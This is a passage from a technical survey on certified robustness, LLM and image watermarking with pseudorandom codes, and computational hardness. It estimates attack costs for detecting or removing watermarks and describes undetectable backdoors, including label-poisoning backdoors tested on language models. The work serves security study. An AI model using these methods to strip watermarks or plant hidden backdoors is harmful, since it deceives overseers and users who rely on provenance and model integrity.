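| Slightly too many small values | 7% | 6 times | 0.045 |

The 81-fold overstatement comes from the alteration that is easiest to detect, and it must involve an image that had almost no robustness. At n = 10,000 no certificate can exceed 3.2σ, or 0.80, so the original radius was at most 0.01.

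The subtler alterations are more worrying. The last one passes the Gaussian test at the usual threshold of 0.01. The test suite from NIST, the US standards institute, detected both on sequences of a million bits, but its pass rates dropped significantly only for sequences longer than 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of just 100 bits for the suite's most sensitive tests. Dahiya and colleagues want standards to require tests of the Gaussian noise itself, since a generator's output can look random while the noise derived from it is skewed.

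An honest operator can get a stronger guarantee than statistical tests provide by generating the noise with AES in counter mode, under a new random key for each picture. Certifying an ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies and 64 random bits per color value takes about 7.5 billion AES blocks, and the birthday term for that many blocks is about 2^(-63). Apart from rounding, the failure probability is then at most α + PRP + 2^(-63), where PRP is again the best advantage against the cipher. This doesn't help if the attacker can replace the software that turns random bits into noise.

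### Rounding errors

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that computer rounding can also invalidate a certificate. When a computer adds noise to a color value, the last digits of the sum can reveal the original value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that checks for these traces. For a single-number input, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an input 0.82 away gets the other label.

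They extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, sorted into two classes. Their classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3, yet every picture has an adversarial example within distance 1. They designed it to cheat and compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A company that knew an inspector's test pictures could pass the inspection by combining such a classifier with an ordinary network.

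Their remedy is to round the noisy images to a coarse grid and draw the rounded values from a precomputed table, using only random integers. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracies changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. The table lookup uses 64-bit random numbers and has its own failure probability, at most 2^(-18) for 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image. This is well below α = 0.001 but would far exceed an α of 2^(-40). The defender can eliminate this risk by counting any doubtful sample as a vote against the certificate.

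The short running time depends on using the same noise for every picture. With new noise each time, certification takes 31.70 seconds. Each certificate remains valid if the noise is reused, but the failures are no longer independent. The expected number of false certificates in a million is still at most 1,000, but one unlucky batch of noise could produce many. An attacker who learned the noise could also look for pictures on which it gives misleading results.

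Rounding errors can also break other kinds of certificates, even for classifiers that were not designed to exploit them. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples just inside the certified radius for up to 23% of attacked inputs with linear classifiers for handwritten digits and up to 15% with a neural network. These figures rely on distances calculated with ordinary computer arithmetic. When the researchers used a rigorous upper bound on the distance instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin et al. recommend interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error at every step.

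### Attacks on the deployed classifier

A certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, but users receive the result of a vote among a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues give a voting rule that outputs a label different from g's with probability at most α and abstains when the vote is too close. With α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving a picture to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is almost tied. The security game counts an abstention as a successful defense, even though the user gets no answer.

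Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested the voting classifier against three attacks that use only its output labels. They attacked 200 ImageNet pictures with up to 2,000 queries each. The attacks had to change the pictures by at least 30 times the certified radius. Classifiers that used fewer noisy copies were harder to attack, because their answers near the boundary varied from one query to the next and disrupted the attacks' searches. Raising σ lowered accuracy without making the classifier much harder to attack. Certification calls for the opposite choices, because more copies and more noise give larger radii.

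Much of the factor of 30 seems to reflect weak attacks, so it does not measure how cautious the certificates are. Dahiya and colleagues quote Cohen and colleagues' results for an attack with full access to an ImageNet classifier, which found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of pictures and within twice the radius for 53%. The classifiers differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. An attacker could also remove some of the randomness that protected the classifiers with few copies by repeating each query and averaging the answers. The certificate holds even against attacks that have not been invented yet.

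### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate doesn't tell an operator whether someone has tampered with an input. It guarantees only that the label stays the same within some distance, whether or not the label is right. If an attacker pushes a picture of a cat far enough into the region that g labels "dog", the altered picture can receive a valid certificate for "dog". The paper's extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75. Smoothing would certify a radius of up to 0.67σ around every input, although the classifier is useless.

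*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard way to combine the certificate with a perturbation budget b. The operator certifies the picture as it arrives and accepts the label only if the certified radius is larger than b. If the operator accepts the label and the attacker stayed within b, the original picture is within the certified radius, so g gives both pictures the same label. Such an attacker can make the operator reject a picture but can't change an accepted label.

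Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds in this case, but point out that g may have mislabeled the original too. The main disagreement is about whether a budget describes real attackers. Changing every color value in a 224 × 224 picture by one step out of 255 moves it a distance of 1.52, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 doesn't cover the change, although nobody would notice it. In general, changing all d color values by the same amount stays within a Euclidean radius R only if that amount is less than R/√d. Slight rotations and shifts of a picture are also unlikely to stay within the radius.

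CIFAR-10 images have fewer values, but the same problem arises. An attack that changes each value by up to 8 steps, like the one in *VanillaBench*, can move an image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. One smoothed classifier that Voráček and Hein tested had a certified accuracy of 18.2% at radius 1.5 and 11.2% at radius 2. The best model in *VanillaBench* was 75.28% accurate under attack. The certified accuracies are lower bounds and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound. They also come from different models, so the true robustness of either model could be far from its reported figure.

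Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend giving only trusted users access to the certificates. That information helps only with attacks beyond the certified radius, because within it the proof holds even against an attacker who knows everything about g.

More broadly, Cullen and colleagues worry about "security theater", in which operators who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They accept the reply that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect overconfidence to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the reply that certificates are currently meant for technical users who understand their limits, and answer that less technical decision-makers will rely on certificates too. Their worry is a prediction about behavior, and they support it by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with a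 study of people who use certificates. Their criticism of the budget is stronger, because anyone can check it by comparing the certified radius with the changes a particular attacker could make.

### Cheaper certificates and average guarantees

Certifying one picture takes thousands of network runs, which is too slow for many services. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of these runs with a proxy, a quick test such as whether the network's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using unlabeled pictures from the same source as the future inputs. In the main version, they compute full certificates for these pictures and set the threshold so that the test rarely passes a picture wrongly.

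The smoothing formula limits how much an attacker can increase the rate of wrong approvals. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, a rate of 2.7% on unaltered pictures can rise to at most 5% under attack, because Φ(Φ^(-1)(0.027) + 0.14/0.5) is about 0.05. The table gives the ImageNet results for this radius and a limit of 5%.

| Method | Pictures certified | Network runs per picture | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
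| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 | For each input |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 | On average |
| Proxy first, full certificate if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 | On average |

The proxy needs one run instead of 1,950, but choosing the label takes another 50 runs either way, so the whole process is about 39 times faster. The measured error rate was 2.29%.

Ordinary smoothing certified and correctly labeled 56.08% of the pictures. A method that analyzes the network directly, without smoothing, reached 35.0% with a different network. The radius of 0.14 is small, covering a one-step change to at most about 1,270 of the 150,528 color values. The new method saves time but doesn't certify more robustness. These accuracies are close to those from 2019, when Cohen and colleagues' classifier with the same σ had 57% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

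The two kinds of guarantee in the table average over different things. In ordinary smoothing, α is a probability over the noise alone, so the chance of a false certificate is at most α (usually 0.1%) for every picture, however unusual. The proxy's 5% is an average over future pictures, the noise and the choice of pictures used to set the threshold. The proxy can therefore be wrong every time on one kind of picture, as long as such pictures make up no more than 5% of the total. Its error rate can also exceed 5% for some choices of the pictures used to set the threshold.

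Like adversarial risk, an average guarantee covers attackers who must alter the picture they are given, but not attackers who can choose one on which the proxy fails. A per-input certificate still works against attackers who choose the picture, if the noise is newly sampled each time and α is small enough for the number of attempts.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, prove another average guarantee, which bounds the error on all future inputs, under any perturbation within a certified radius, using only the classifier's performance on its training data. Their classifier averages over random changes to both the network's weights and the input. The final theorem leaves a constant unstated, but a lemma for unperturbed inputs is explicit. With m training examples, it bounds the error by the training error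 plus 4√((KL + ln(6m/δ))/(m − 1)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails and KL measures how far the distribution of the weights is from one fixed before training.

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the added term is 7.9 percentage points even if KL is 0, and the bound becomes vacuous once KL exceeds about 3,100. Modern networks have millions of weights, so the bound is informative only if training moves each weight very little relative to the random changes.

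## Watermark detectors: an asymptotic proof tested at real sizes

A watermark detector has to tolerate small changes to its input, as a smoothed classifier does, but it also depends on a secret key. The operator of a text or image generator hides a signal in every output, and the detector uses the key to classify a given text or picture as marked or unmarked. It should still recognize a marked text after someone has replaced some of the words, yet people without the key should be unable to tell marked text from unmarked text.

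Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, proposed a way to get both. Generators make random choices, such as which of several plausible words comes next. Christ and Gunn replace this randomness with a codeword, a string of n bits that looks random without the key but that the key holder can recognize even after errors. Their definition of a pseudorandom code has three conditions, all asymptotic:

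- Robustness: the detector recognizes a codeword after a limited share of its bits have changed, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: the detector rejects any fixed string chosen without regard to the key, except with negligible probability.
- Pseudorandomness: a polynomial-time attacker who sees many codewords has only a negligible advantage in telling them from random strings.

In the public-key version, pseudorandomness must hold even if everyone has the encoding key. Robustness is a weaker guarantee than low adversarial risk, because it covers only changes that don't depend on the keys. Raising the security parameter lengthens the codeword as well as the key, and the codeword has to fit into a single output.

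### From codeword to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each choice of token can be broken into a series of binary decisions, each producing a 0 or a 1. Suppose the model would choose 1 with probability p. Christ and Gunn use a codeword bit to bias the decision while keeping the overall probability of a 1 at p. The resulting text bit differs from the codeword bit with probability |p − 1/2|. If p is 0.5, the two bits always match. If p is 0.9, they differ 40% of the time, and if p is 0 or 1, the text bit carries no information about the codeword.

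*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy of realistic text at only about one bit per word. Most of the model's decisions are therefore nearly certain, and a marked text contains many errors before anyone edits it.

### Sparse parity checks

The secret key is a list of r parity checks, each covering w of the n positions (the papers write t for w). A check holds if the bits at its positions include an even number of 1s after the detector removes a fixed mask. All the checks hold for an error-free codeword, but only about half hold for a random string. If each bit of a codeword flips with probability p, a check holds with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2p)^w/2. The detector reports a watermark if well over half of the checks hold.

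Shorter checks are more likely to hold despite errors. With 10% errors, about 76% of checks hold for w = 3, compared with 52% for w = 14. But if w stays constant as n grows, an attacker can try every check in polynomial time. Christ and Gunn therefore let w grow in proportion to log n. The number of possible checks then grows faster than any polynomial in n, and the detector can still tolerate a constant rate of errors.

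Christ and Gunn's proof of pseudorandomness uses one or both of two assumptions. The encoder uses g fresh random bits to combine the columns of a public matrix, then flips some bits of the result. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the assumption that nobody can efficiently distinguish such strings from random ones, even given the matrix. The planted XOR assumption is that nobody can efficiently distinguish a matrix with a hidden sparse check from a random matrix. The proof needs either both assumptions against polynomial-time attackers, or LPN alone against attackers who run for time 2^(O(√n)).

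Whether an asymptotic assumption holds can depend on details that its notation hides. An earlier version of the paper relied on the planted XOR assumption with a number of samples proportional to n. A reviewer pointed out a theorem showing that this assumption is false, and Christ and Gunn lowered the number to n^(1−Ω(1)), or n raised to some constant power below 1. At n = 2^17, n^0.99 is still 89% of n, so an operator can't tell from the corrected assumption how many samples are safe.

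The proofs also lose security at real sizes. The proof based on planted XOR uses a hybrid argument over the r checks and loses a factor of r, or about 17 bits when r is close to 2^17. The proof from LPN alone shows that the public matrix is almost random. For a simplified version of the code, the matrix's distance from random is at most r × 2^(−(μ − g)/2), where μ is the logarithm of the number of choices for each check. With n = 2^17 and w = 14, μ is about 102, so the bound guarantees nothing once g passes 68. An attacker who has the matrix can try all 2^g combinations of the encoder's random bits, so this proof can't guarantee more than about 68 bits of security, whatever g the operator picks.

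### Costs at proposed sizes

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many operations attacks on this design need (LDPC stands for low-density parity-check). Christ and Gunn had not given concrete sizes for text, so Wang and colleagues chose a generous one, n = 2^17, which allows 4,096 tokens of 32 bits each. They assume the attacker has the public encoding key. Two of their attacks detect the watermark without the secret key, and a third makes the detector miss a marked output. The table gives the estimates for text.

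| Positions per check (w) | Errors tolerated | Detecting the mark, particular key | Detecting the mark, any of many keys | Making the detector miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.4% | 2^21 | 2^23 | 2^72 |
| 5 | 18.1% | 2^37 | 2^27 | 2^74 |
| 7 | 13.7% | 2^52 | 2^43 | 2^74 |
| 10 | 10.1% | 2^73 | 2^66 | 2^74 |
| 14 | 7.4% | 2^100 | 2^94 | 2^73 |

The fourth column reflects a flaw in key generation that makes some keys much weaker than others. At w = 3 and w = 4, nearly every key for text is weak. Wang and colleagues propose a new procedure that makes weak keys negligibly rare, but its running time grows as n³ instead of n². Ignoring constant factors, a computer that performs four billion operations a second would need about six and a half days to generate a key for n = 2^17, compared with about four seconds with the original procedure.

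For images, Wang and colleagues used the settings published in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024), where n is 2^14. Detecting the mark takes about 2^22 operations at w = 3, roughly a millisecond of computing, and 2^45 at w = 7. Gunn and colleagues wrote that a larger w hides the mark from more powerful attackers but makes it less robust, and they used w = 3 in their robustness experiments. There are only about 2^39 possible checks at w = 3, so the scheme could not have offered 128-bit security.

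Keeping the encoding key private doesn't solve the problem at w = 3. Christ and colleagues note that someone with only marked images can recover the secret key in about n³ steps. For n = 2^14, that is 2^42 steps, or about 18 minutes at four billion steps a second.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks on real generators. On pictures from Stable Diffusion with w = 3, the two detection attacks recognized 93% and 96% of marked images with no false alarms. In a test of the third attack on 100 marked images, the detector missed 67% when the attack could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

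The text watermark failed even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues applied it to a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 1,024 tokens per text. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the legitimate detector could not find the mark. At 1.4, it found the mark in 60% of texts, but these were hard to read and often mixed languages. At 1.6 and above, the texts were almost unreadable.

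### Why the theorem still holds

None of these results contradicts Christ and Gunn's theorem. In the theorem, n grows without limit and w grows with it, so the computation needed to detect the mark eventually exceeds any polynomial. The theorem does not cover the third attack, because the attacker uses the public key to choose the changes. A real operator has to pick a particular n, and the output length limits the choice.

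Wang and colleagues find that 128-bit security requires n to exceed 2^24, whatever the value of w. The longest text output they consider has 32,768 tokens, which gives at most 2^20 bits, and the largest images allow 2^16. Text would have to be more than 16 times as long, and images would need more than 256 times as many values. An operator can strengthen a cipher by lengthening its key without changing the message, but a longer codeword requires a longer text.

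Even 2^24 is only a minimum, because the estimated computation for the third attack includes a factor of n³ for arithmetic. At n = 2^17, this factor accounts for 51 of the roughly 73 bits, so a more efficient implementation could reduce the computation considerably. The estimate also assumes 32 bits per token, whereas the DeepSeek model's vocabulary provides only 18. At 18 bits per token, 2^24 bits would fill about 932,000 tokens.

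Tolerating errors makes the shortage worse. The next table shows the code length at which finding a particular key's secret checks takes about 2^128 operations, and the error rate the detector can tolerate at that length.

| Positions per check (w) | Code length | Errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2^32 | 21% |
| 11 | 2^26 | 15% |
| 13 | 2^23 | 11% |
| 15 | 2^20 | 8% |

The readings from DeepSeek's marked texts had a 20% error rate, even at the temperature that made the texts unreadable. Tolerating that rate at this security level requires a code of about four billion bits. At n = 2^17, the same error rate limits w to 4.

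Part of this limit comes from a detection threshold that suits asymptotic proofs. Christ and Gunn's detector requires the share of checks that hold to exceed one half by r^(−1/4), which is 5.3 percentage points for n = 2^17. That threshold is about 38 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. An operator who accepts a false alarm rate of 2^(-40) could lower the margin to about 1 percentage point and raise w to 6 or 7. The improvement isn't enough, since detecting the mark at w = 7 still takes only 2^52 operations for a particular key.

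The encoder's noise creates a similar conflict. LPN is hard only because the encoder flips some bits, but each flipped bit reduces the number of other errors the detector can tolerate. At w = 3, Gunn and colleagues' encoder flips 1.8% of the bits, although the detector could tolerate 21.9%. Wang and colleagues estimate that defeating the detector takes 2^57 operations at 1.8% noise and 2^244 at 21.9%. They recommend adding more noise, which would leave less room for errors caused by editing.

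Secrecy is easy if the code doesn't have to tolerate many errors. Christ and Gunn describe a simple code in which a pseudorandom function computes each bit from the previous ℓ bits. With ℓ = 128, repeated blocks start to reveal the pattern only after about 2^64 codewords. But one wrong bit spoils every check that includes it, so the error rate has to stay well below 1/128. At a 10% error rate, detecting the watermark would take on the order of a trillion bits.

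Low entropy further limits how much code a text can carry. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) report in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that earlier robust schemes need entropy per token that grows with vocabulary size, unless the schemes rely on strong assumptions about the text. They construct a scheme that needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens. This makes ordinary text easier to mark, but the number of tokens still limits the length of the code. If each token carries one bit of the code, a code of 2^15 bits needs 32,768 tokens.

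### The permuted Reed–Solomon code

Christ and colleagues addressed a weakness shared by all earlier pseudorandom codes. Each earlier code hides a structure that involves only about log n of the codeword's n positions, so an attacker can find it in roughly n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The new design uses Reed–Solomon codes, a standard family in which the message is the k coefficients of a polynomial and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at n points. Each value is a symbol of several bits. The encoder uses the secret key to shuffle the positions and relabel the symbols separately at each position, then adds random errors.

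Under the permuted codes conjecture, the result looks random to every polynomial-time attacker. Christ and colleagues show that the conjecture follows from an older one about permuted puzzles. They also show that on the order of log n codewords look random even to attackers with unlimited time, and that the conjecture would be false in general if the encoder left out the shuffling, the relabeling or the errors.

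In this design, robustness no longer depends on secrecy. The detector tolerates a constant share of insertions, deletions and replacements, even when they are chosen by an attacker who knows the key and has unlimited computing time. An attacker who learns to recognize the mark therefore still can't defeat the detector within that limit. However, for text with α bits of entropy per token, the tolerated share is only on the order of α^7, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 1/2, this is 0.8% of the text, times an unstated constant.

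Liu and Sakzad (2026), in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, calculated how well one test can recognize the mark without the key. They find that the attacker must collect about 6/√D marked responses under a single key, where D measures how much each pair of responses reveals. If the code uses its whole alphabet and a symbol survives the errors with probability ρ, this is roughly 6√2 × √(k!)/ρ^(2k) responses.

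The conjecture sets k = n^(1/5), so q grows faster than any polynomial in n and the test doesn't refute it. But at ordinary sizes, that choice gives almost no protection. For n = 128, n^(1/5) is about 2.6. If half of the symbols survive, the attacker needs about 200 responses for k = 2 and 1,300 for k = 3. Raising q to 2^128 with k = n^(1/5) would take about 40 million symbols. An operator can do much better by choosing the largest k that the detector can decode efficiently, which is about nρ². With n = 128 and k = 32, the test needs about 2^126 responses.

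Such values are hard to reach in real text, because a symbol is correct only if all its bits are. Liu and Sakzad prove, under a simplified error model, that if a model flips more than 29.3% of the bits on average, no useful message can be decoded efficiently, however long the text. Llama-2-7B flips 44.5%. The operator can lower this rate by skipping decisions in which the less likely outcome falls below a minimum probability, but then fewer decisions carry the code.

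The table shows how many responses the test needs for two settings of that minimum. The ranges cover an additional symbol error rate of 10% to 20%, for example from editing.

| Model | Minimum probability | 300-word responses | 500-word responses | Words needed for 2^128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.2 | 2^48–2^58 | 2^64–2^85 | 976–1,630 |
| GPT-2 | 0.4 | 2^82–2^101 | 2^134–2^162 | 396–485 |
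| Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 2^29–2^32 | 2^39–2^42 | 3,493–4,423 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4 | 2^35–2^43 | 2^58–2^71 | 1,011–1,247 |

Current models can produce texts this long, but not texts as long as the parity-check code requires. However, these lengths guarantee 128-bit security only against this one test, and a better test would require longer texts. Llama-2-7B needs longer texts than GPT-2 because its next word is more often predictable. If newer models are even more predictable, they will need longer texts than Llama-2-7B.

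Liu and Sakzad checked their formula on short codes of 17 symbols, assuming the attacker knows which decisions carry the code. The measured attack effort mostly matched the predictions to within 0.3 bits. The key for such a code has about 2^800 possible values, yet for k = 3 the test separated watermarked from unwatermarked GPT-2 text perfectly with 1,000 responses.

The experiment also showed that greater secrecy made the legitimate detector less accurate. Raising k from 2 to 4 increased the number of GPT-2 responses the attacker needed from about 120 to about 8,000, but the chance that the detector scored a marked text above an unmarked one fell from 98% to 86%.

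The table counts responses rather than operations, and the operator has some control over how many responses an attacker can collect. A service that writes a billion responses a day under one key would produce 2^29 in about 13 hours. The test would then take roughly 2^63 operations, which is feasible. Changing the key after every 2^20 responses would raise the total number of responses needed to about 2^38, because only pairs with the same key provide evidence. But the service would use about 350,000 keys a year, and the detector would have to try every key on every text, multiplying both its running time and the bound on its false alarm rate by 350,000.

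Researchers continue to propose codes based on other assumptions. *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi, 2026) builds one on a variant of the 1978 McEliece encryption scheme. A new assumption may allow a shorter code for the same security, but the codeword must still fit into one output.

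## Hardness results: when robustness cannot be learned or checked efficiently

Cryptographic assumptions can also work against the defender. If training a robust classifier would require breaking a cipher, nobody can train one in practice, even if one exists. These theorems are usually asymptotic too, so they may not rule anything out for a particular network if it is too small.

### Tasks that efficient learners cannot solve robustly

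*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. To argue that data is not the problem, the paper proves that, for many kinds of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists and computing time is unlimited. It then constructs a task in which finding a robust classifier takes too much computation.

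Degwekar and colleagues give a simpler task, which hides a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k. Each example is built as follows:

1. Choose a label y, either 0 or 1, and a random string x.
2. Compute the single bit F(k, x), flip it if y = 1, and call the result c.
3. Encode x and c together with an error-correcting code.
4. Put y itself in front as an extra bit.

A learner gets perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs by reading the first bit. An attacker can prevent this by setting that bit to 0, which changes at most one bit of the input. The classifier then has to recover y from x and c, which means predicting F(k, x) for a new x. A classifier with the key k can do this even if the attacker has also changed up to an eighth of the encoded string. About 128 examples contain enough information to determine a 128-bit key, but computing the key from them would mean breaking the pseudorandom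 function.

Degwekar and colleagues state the result asymptotically, but their argument also gives a number. Suppose x has 128 bits and the learner sees m examples. If F were truly random, the learner could only guess, unless the test string had already appeared in training. Therefore

accuracy on altered inputs ≤ 1/2 + PRF(t′, m + 1) + m/2^129,

where PRF is the best advantage against F and t′ is slightly more than the learner's running time. If F outputs one bit of AES-128, a learner with 2^30 examples and 2^73 operations is right at most 50% of the time, plus about 3 × 10^(-17). Abstaining doesn't help, because an altered input with label 1 looks like an honest input with label 0. This impossibility result holds at ordinary key lengths.

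Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use polynomial time only as a rough stand-in for efficiency, and one of their learning tasks shows how rough it can be. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can separate unaltered examples by solving linear equations. The attacker flips some bits at random, which turns the task into learning parity with noise, the problem behind the parity-check watermark. A robust classifier exists, but it needs a secret shortcut that works only if the number of flipped bits is on the order of the square root of the input length.

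In their outline, the input is eight times as long as the message it encodes, and the attacker flips 0.1√m of the input's m bits. For a 1,000-bit message, that is about 9 bits out of 8,000. A learner can pick 1,000 positions at random and solve for the codeword, which works if the attacker flipped none of them. This happens about 30% of the time, so the task is easy at this size. The input would have to be about 44 million bits long before this method needed 2^128 tries. More noise would allow shorter inputs, but only if the secret shortcut still worked.

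The hardness proof for Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's own task needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only learners that use statistical queries. Such a learner asks for approximate averages over the data distribution instead of looking at individual examples. Many common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description. These queries don't count toward q because they go to the data rather than the classifier. The proof shows that robust learning takes at least 2^(d^c) very precise queries, where d is the number of values in an input and c is an unspecified positive constant. The table shows how much this bound depends on c.

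| Exponent c | Queries for a CIFAR-10 picture (d = 3,072) | d needed for 2^128 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 5 | 10^21 |
| 0.5 | 2^55 | 16,384 |
| 0.9 | 2^1,376 | 219 |

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replace the restriction on learners with a cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). The classifier has to distinguish random strings from the output of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, a task that is easy only for someone who knows the factors of a large number N. The hardness result is again asymptotic and gives no size for N.

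Degwekar and colleagues also found that the robust classifier for this task is efficient only for a constant number of changed bits, because it undoes an attack by trying every possible set of changes. For a 3,072-bit string, undoing 3 changes takes about 5 billion trials, and undoing 10 takes about 2^94. Adding an error-correcting code solves this problem.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

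*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver a classifier that behaves normally but contains a backdoor. The company could then use a secret key to slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The paper gives two kinds of backdoor, which differ in what they hide and from whom.

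| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Affected models | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |
| Tester who can only query the model | Cannot detect the backdoor | Cannot detect it |
| Tester who has the weights and training data | May detect it, but cannot use it | Cannot detect it |
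| Someone who has seen altered inputs | Cannot make new ones | Can make new ones after seeing one input before and after alteration |

The random-feature backdoor has two variants. One assumes that lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are hard. The other assumes the same of the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. In both, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

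Like the defense by Garg and colleagues, the signature backdoor relies on digital signatures, but it uses them to hide an attack. The backdoored classifier behaves differently only when part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, so a tester who can only submit queries must forge a signature to detect the backdoor. With a 128-bit signature scheme, the tester's chance of forging one within 2^73 operations is again at most 2^(-55).

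The input also needs room for the signature. Pictures of ordinary size are already large enough for this theorem to apply. A 512-bit signature and one further bit would fit into the lowest bits of 513 of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 picture, changing the picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.09. They would not fit into a loan application with five 64-bit fields.

The sizes are less clear for the random-feature backdoor. For the lattice-based variant, the theorem allows any constant ε > 0 and guarantees a backdoor that changes at most d^ε of an input's d values. For a CIFAR-10 image, ε = 0.1 gives about two values. A tester could examine all 4.7 million pairs of values one by one, so "undetectable" means little at that setting. With ε = 0.5, the backdoor changes up to 55 values and the search is far larger. The asymptotic theorem does not fix ε or bound the tester's advantage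 for a lattice problem of the resulting size, as a concrete version would have to.

The random-feature backdoor applies to networks that keep their first layer random, whereas modern networks train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor can survive further training, but they leave open whether the random-feature backdoor can.

### Why certificates for single inputs still work

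Goldwasser and colleagues apply their result to training algorithms meant to produce robust classifiers. A dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that is indistinguishable from the robust one to every efficient tester but has an adversarial example near every input.

Undetectable backdoors limit any checker, meaning a program that tests whether a network f is robust near a given input. Suppose the checker wrongly approves the backdoored network with probability at most α. Its output can be used to distinguish the backdoored network from the honest one, so it approves the honest network with probability at most α plus the best distinguishing advantage. A checker that rarely approves the backdoored network must therefore reject the honest network almost every time, even though the honest network is robust. This argument needs the random-feature backdoor for checkers that read the weights,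 but the signature backdoor is enough for checkers that only submit queries.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because its certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. The proof assumes nothing about how f behaves, so it holds even if a dishonest company trained f. The signature backdoor moves a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 0.09, well within the certified radius of 0.57 in the earlier smoothing example, so g would give the original and altered pictures the same label. The backdoor is still in f, but the noise added by smoothing almost always destroys the signature.

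The operator must use g for every prediction and take the precautions described earlier against faulty noise and rounding errors, because a dishonest company could design f to exploit them.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a similar defense and recommend caution. A company that knows how much noise the operator will add can design a backdoor that makes larger changes. The operator can add more noise, but enough to cover large changes may make the classifier useless.

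The operator could also require proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly, using random numbers the operator supplied. This works if the company provides only computing power, but is much harder if the operator also relies on the company to choose the algorithm.

### Backdoors planted through training labels

The dishonest trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' work controls either the finished model or the random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker who controls only the labels of some training examples can hide a backdoor equally well. The attacker picks a secret rule for which inputs trigger the bad behavior, then labels the examples accordingly.

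Kaneko's answer is no, because planting the rule this way requires the model to learn it from examples. Suppose training on m labeled examples produces a model that follows the secret rule on new inputs with error at most ε. A defender with m labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and, with the same probability of success, get a copy of the rule with error at most ε. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

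This argument has no security parameter and its reduction loses nothing, so it applies to a single network of any size. But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and having the model's weights doesn't automatically provide them. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't address detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues.

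Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The table gives the ranges across the four models when the attacker used 10,000 triggering examples and the defender had the same number. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number in one secret position at least 512? | 86–94% | 85–93% |
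| Is a secret weighted sum, modulo 1,024, at least 512? | 50–51% | 48–51% |

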